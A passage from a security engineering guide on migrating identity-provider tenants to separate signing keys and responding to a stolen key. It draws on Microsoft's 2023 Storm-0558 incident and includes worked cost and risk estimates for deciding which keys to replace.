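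3. Link existing accounts to the new issuer, so that Ana doesn't appear in payroll as a new employee.
4. Start signing the tenant's tokens with its new key. For a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, applications accept both issuers for this tenant, and the provider can switch back if logins fail.
5. Make the applications refuse the old issuer for this tenant, and run the rejection test with the old key and with another tenant's key.
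6. After the last tenant has moved, remove the old issuer from all settings and the old key from its key set. Repeat the test with the old key, then destroy the private key.

The tenant is no safer after step 4, because its applications still accept the shared key. It becomes safer only at step 5, when the applications start refusing old tokens that name a tenant that has moved.

Suppose the provider moves 10 tenants a week. If it completes step 5 for each batch, the shared key opens 100 fewer pairs of tenant and application every week:

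| Tenants that have completed step 5 | Pairs the shared key opens | Pairs it opens if step 5 waits until the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 50 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 190 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 |

The ministry should move soon after the test tenant and a few small customers, because it has the most to gain. Leaving the difficult customers until last is risky, because migrations often stall before the end and those customers may include the ones an attacker wants most.

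### A forgotten relying party

One application left off the migration list can keep the old shared key in use for everyone. Suppose a factory owned by Alder has a clocking-in system that still uses the old issuer. After the migration, the provider removes the old key, and at six the next morning 300 workers can't clock in. An engineer restores the key, planning to remove it again on Friday. If the other applications still have the old issuer in their settings, a thief with the old key can again forge tokens that all of them will accept.

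The 2021 outage began with a milder version of this problem, when engineers kept a key longer than usual for a migration. This is sometimes unavoidable, but somebody has to set an end date and limit what the key can be used for until then.

The provider can find such applications by searching its records for tokens issued under the old issuer. The search should cover at least a year, because some applications run only for an annual audit or tax return. The provider can also refuse logins through the old issuer for an hour at a quiet time and see who calls the help desk. Removing the public key for an hour would be a poor test, because applications with a saved copy would keep working.

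Neither method finds an application that nobody uses. An archive with no logins for two years may still accept a forged token, so step 6 ends with a test of every system on the network, including those the provider believes are switched off.

When the clocking-in system turns up, the provider doesn't have to bring back the old key. It can create a new key for this one application, use it to sign the application's tokens in the old issuer's name, and publish the new public key at the old address. If the clocking-in system reads its keys from that address, it will start working again without any change to its settings. If it has a fixed copy of the old public key, someone at Alder has to update it. The provider can still delete the old private key, but the other applications must still stop trusting the old issuer, or they will accept tokens signed with the new key too.

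### When one key is stolen

Suppose Birchwood's email service records a token signed with Birchwood's key that the provider never issued. The provider should stop the forgeries before it looks for their source. In 2023 diagnosis took Microsoft longer than withdrawing the key, according to the Board:

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 June | The State Department tells Microsoft about the intrusion |
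| 23 June | Microsoft notifies the Commerce Department |
| 24 June | Microsoft invalidates the stolen key |
| 26 June | Microsoft establishes that the intruders forged tokens with a consumer key |
| 27 June | Microsoft gives the incident its highest urgency rating |
| By 3 July | Microsoft has cleared saved credentials, corrected its software and replaced other signing keys |
| 10 July | Microsoft gives the FBI a list of affected US accounts |

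The Board doesn't explain why Microsoft invalidated the key two days before it established how the intruders were using it.

The provider stops signing with Birchwood's key, removes it from the key set and starts using a new one. An emergency replacement skips the usual overlap between old and new keys, so applications that saved the old key set may reject genuine tokens and accept forged ones for up to 24 hours. If the provider always publishes a spare key in advance, applications already have the next key and users can log in throughout. The spare's private half must be stored where a thief who took the first key couldn't also have reached it.

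After a key is stolen, the provider has to make every application discard its old copy of the key set. Many applications fetch a fresh set when they receive an unknown key identifier, so a test login signed with a new key can force the change, provided they replace the old set rather than add to it. The test has to reach every server that keeps its own copy. In the March 2021 outage, some storage systems used outdated key information for 12 hours after Microsoft had corrected it. After a theft, the same delay would give the thief that much longer to use the stolen key.

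Removing the key affects only new tokens, so applications also have to end sessions and cancel other credentials that a forged token may have produced. The Board recommends that providers link all tokens from the same login and show these links in customers' logs, so that investigators can trace and cancel the tokens together.

To find tokens that the provider never issued, investigators compare the tokens that Birchwood's applications accepted with the provider's records. Microsoft first suspected malware on users' devices, and on its advice Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent the first two days of its investigation collecting victims' devices. Microsoft began to doubt that theory when its analysts found mail credentials that matched no token in its logs.

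Partitioning shortens this search. At the token volumes assumed earlier, Birchwood's applications accept about 40,000 tokens a day, so the provider would have to check 1.2 million tokens in 30 days of logs, compared with 240 million for a shared key. After withdrawing the key, the provider should keep recording attempts to use it. The Board reports that Storm-0558 kept trying to use the invalid key, which helped Microsoft work out how far the intruders had got.

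Some cloud providers put secret data in their tokens, and a token without it is probably a forgery. A thief who studies genuine tokens may learn to copy the data, so the Board treats this check only as an early warning. The Board also recommends keeping logs for as long as a key is in use and at least two years after it expires. A provider that has 200 keys and replaces them quarterly would keep logs for about 1,800 keys at any time.

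The provider should tell Birchwood which key the thief had, when he could have used it, and which accounts he entered. It should also say what it doesn't know yet. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that the intruders had taken data on 21 June, but logs later showed that they first got in on 6 June. Commerce couldn't check this because it hadn't bought the licence that included logs of older activity.

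The notice should not go only to Birchwood's email, which the thief may be reading. In 2023 Microsoft used text messages, recovery addresses and its authenticator app, but some victims dismissed the warnings as spam. The FBI eventually contacted every account owner it had identified. A provider with 200 tenants can agree on a telephone number with each one in advance.

### Deciding which other keys to replace

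According to the Board, Microsoft replaced its other consumer and enterprise signing keys in 2023, as well as the stolen one. In July of that year, Microsoft wrote that it had invalidated every consumer key active before the incident, and that its enterprise keys "were not impacted". Both accounts can be true if Microsoft replaced the enterprise keys as a precaution.

Microsoft had reason to be cautious because it didn't know how the thief had got the key. The Board considers such a theft far more serious than one with a known cause, since the company can't tell whether it has closed the hole. For the example service, the right response depends on how the thief got Birchwood's key:

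| Known route | Keys to replace |
|---|---|
| A stray backup of Birchwood's key | 1 |
| A server that signs for 20 tenants | 20 |
| The signing service, deployment system or an administrator with access to everything | 200 |
| Unknown | 200 |

The last row may be warranted even when each tenant has its own key, and the earlier model gives a rough estimate of the risk. In that model, each key had a 1% yearly chance of being stolen separately and a 0.5% chance of being exposed in a common-cause compromise. If Birchwood's key is exposed and the provider knows nothing else, the chance that all 200 are exposed is 0.5 / 1.495, or about one in three.

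Suppose an emergency replacement costs $500 per tenant, mostly in support calls, and each exposed tenant costs $10,000, as before. Replacing the other 199 keys costs about $100,000. With a one-in-three chance of a common cause, leaving them in place costs about $663,000 on average (one third of 199 × $10,000). The provider should replace them all unless its evidence brings that chance below 5%.

A lack of suspicious activity in the other 199 tenants' logs is not strong enough evidence that their keys were not stolen. A thief with all 200 keys could limit his targets to avoid detection, as Storm-0558 probably did. A forensic finding that explains the theft, such as a download record for a stray backup of the one stolen key, would be much stronger evidence.

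A provider that suspects its signing service is compromised should generate replacement keys on separate, freshly built systems with different administrators, to keep the thief from taking them too. It should also replace keys it no longer signs with, because the stolen Microsoft key was one of those.

Routine replacements prepare a provider for this emergency. A provider that automatically replaces 800 keys a year, or about three every working day, could probably replace all 200 within a day or two by running the same software early. A provider that replaces keys by hand would need 400 hours of work at the rate assumed above, in the same week that its staff are investigating the theft.

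The 50 customers who install SAML certificates themselves will take longest. The provider can't remove an old certificate from an application it doesn't run, so assertions forged with a stolen key will keep working there until the customer acts. The provider should phone these customers first and ask them to install the new certificate that day or turn off single sign-on for the application until they can.
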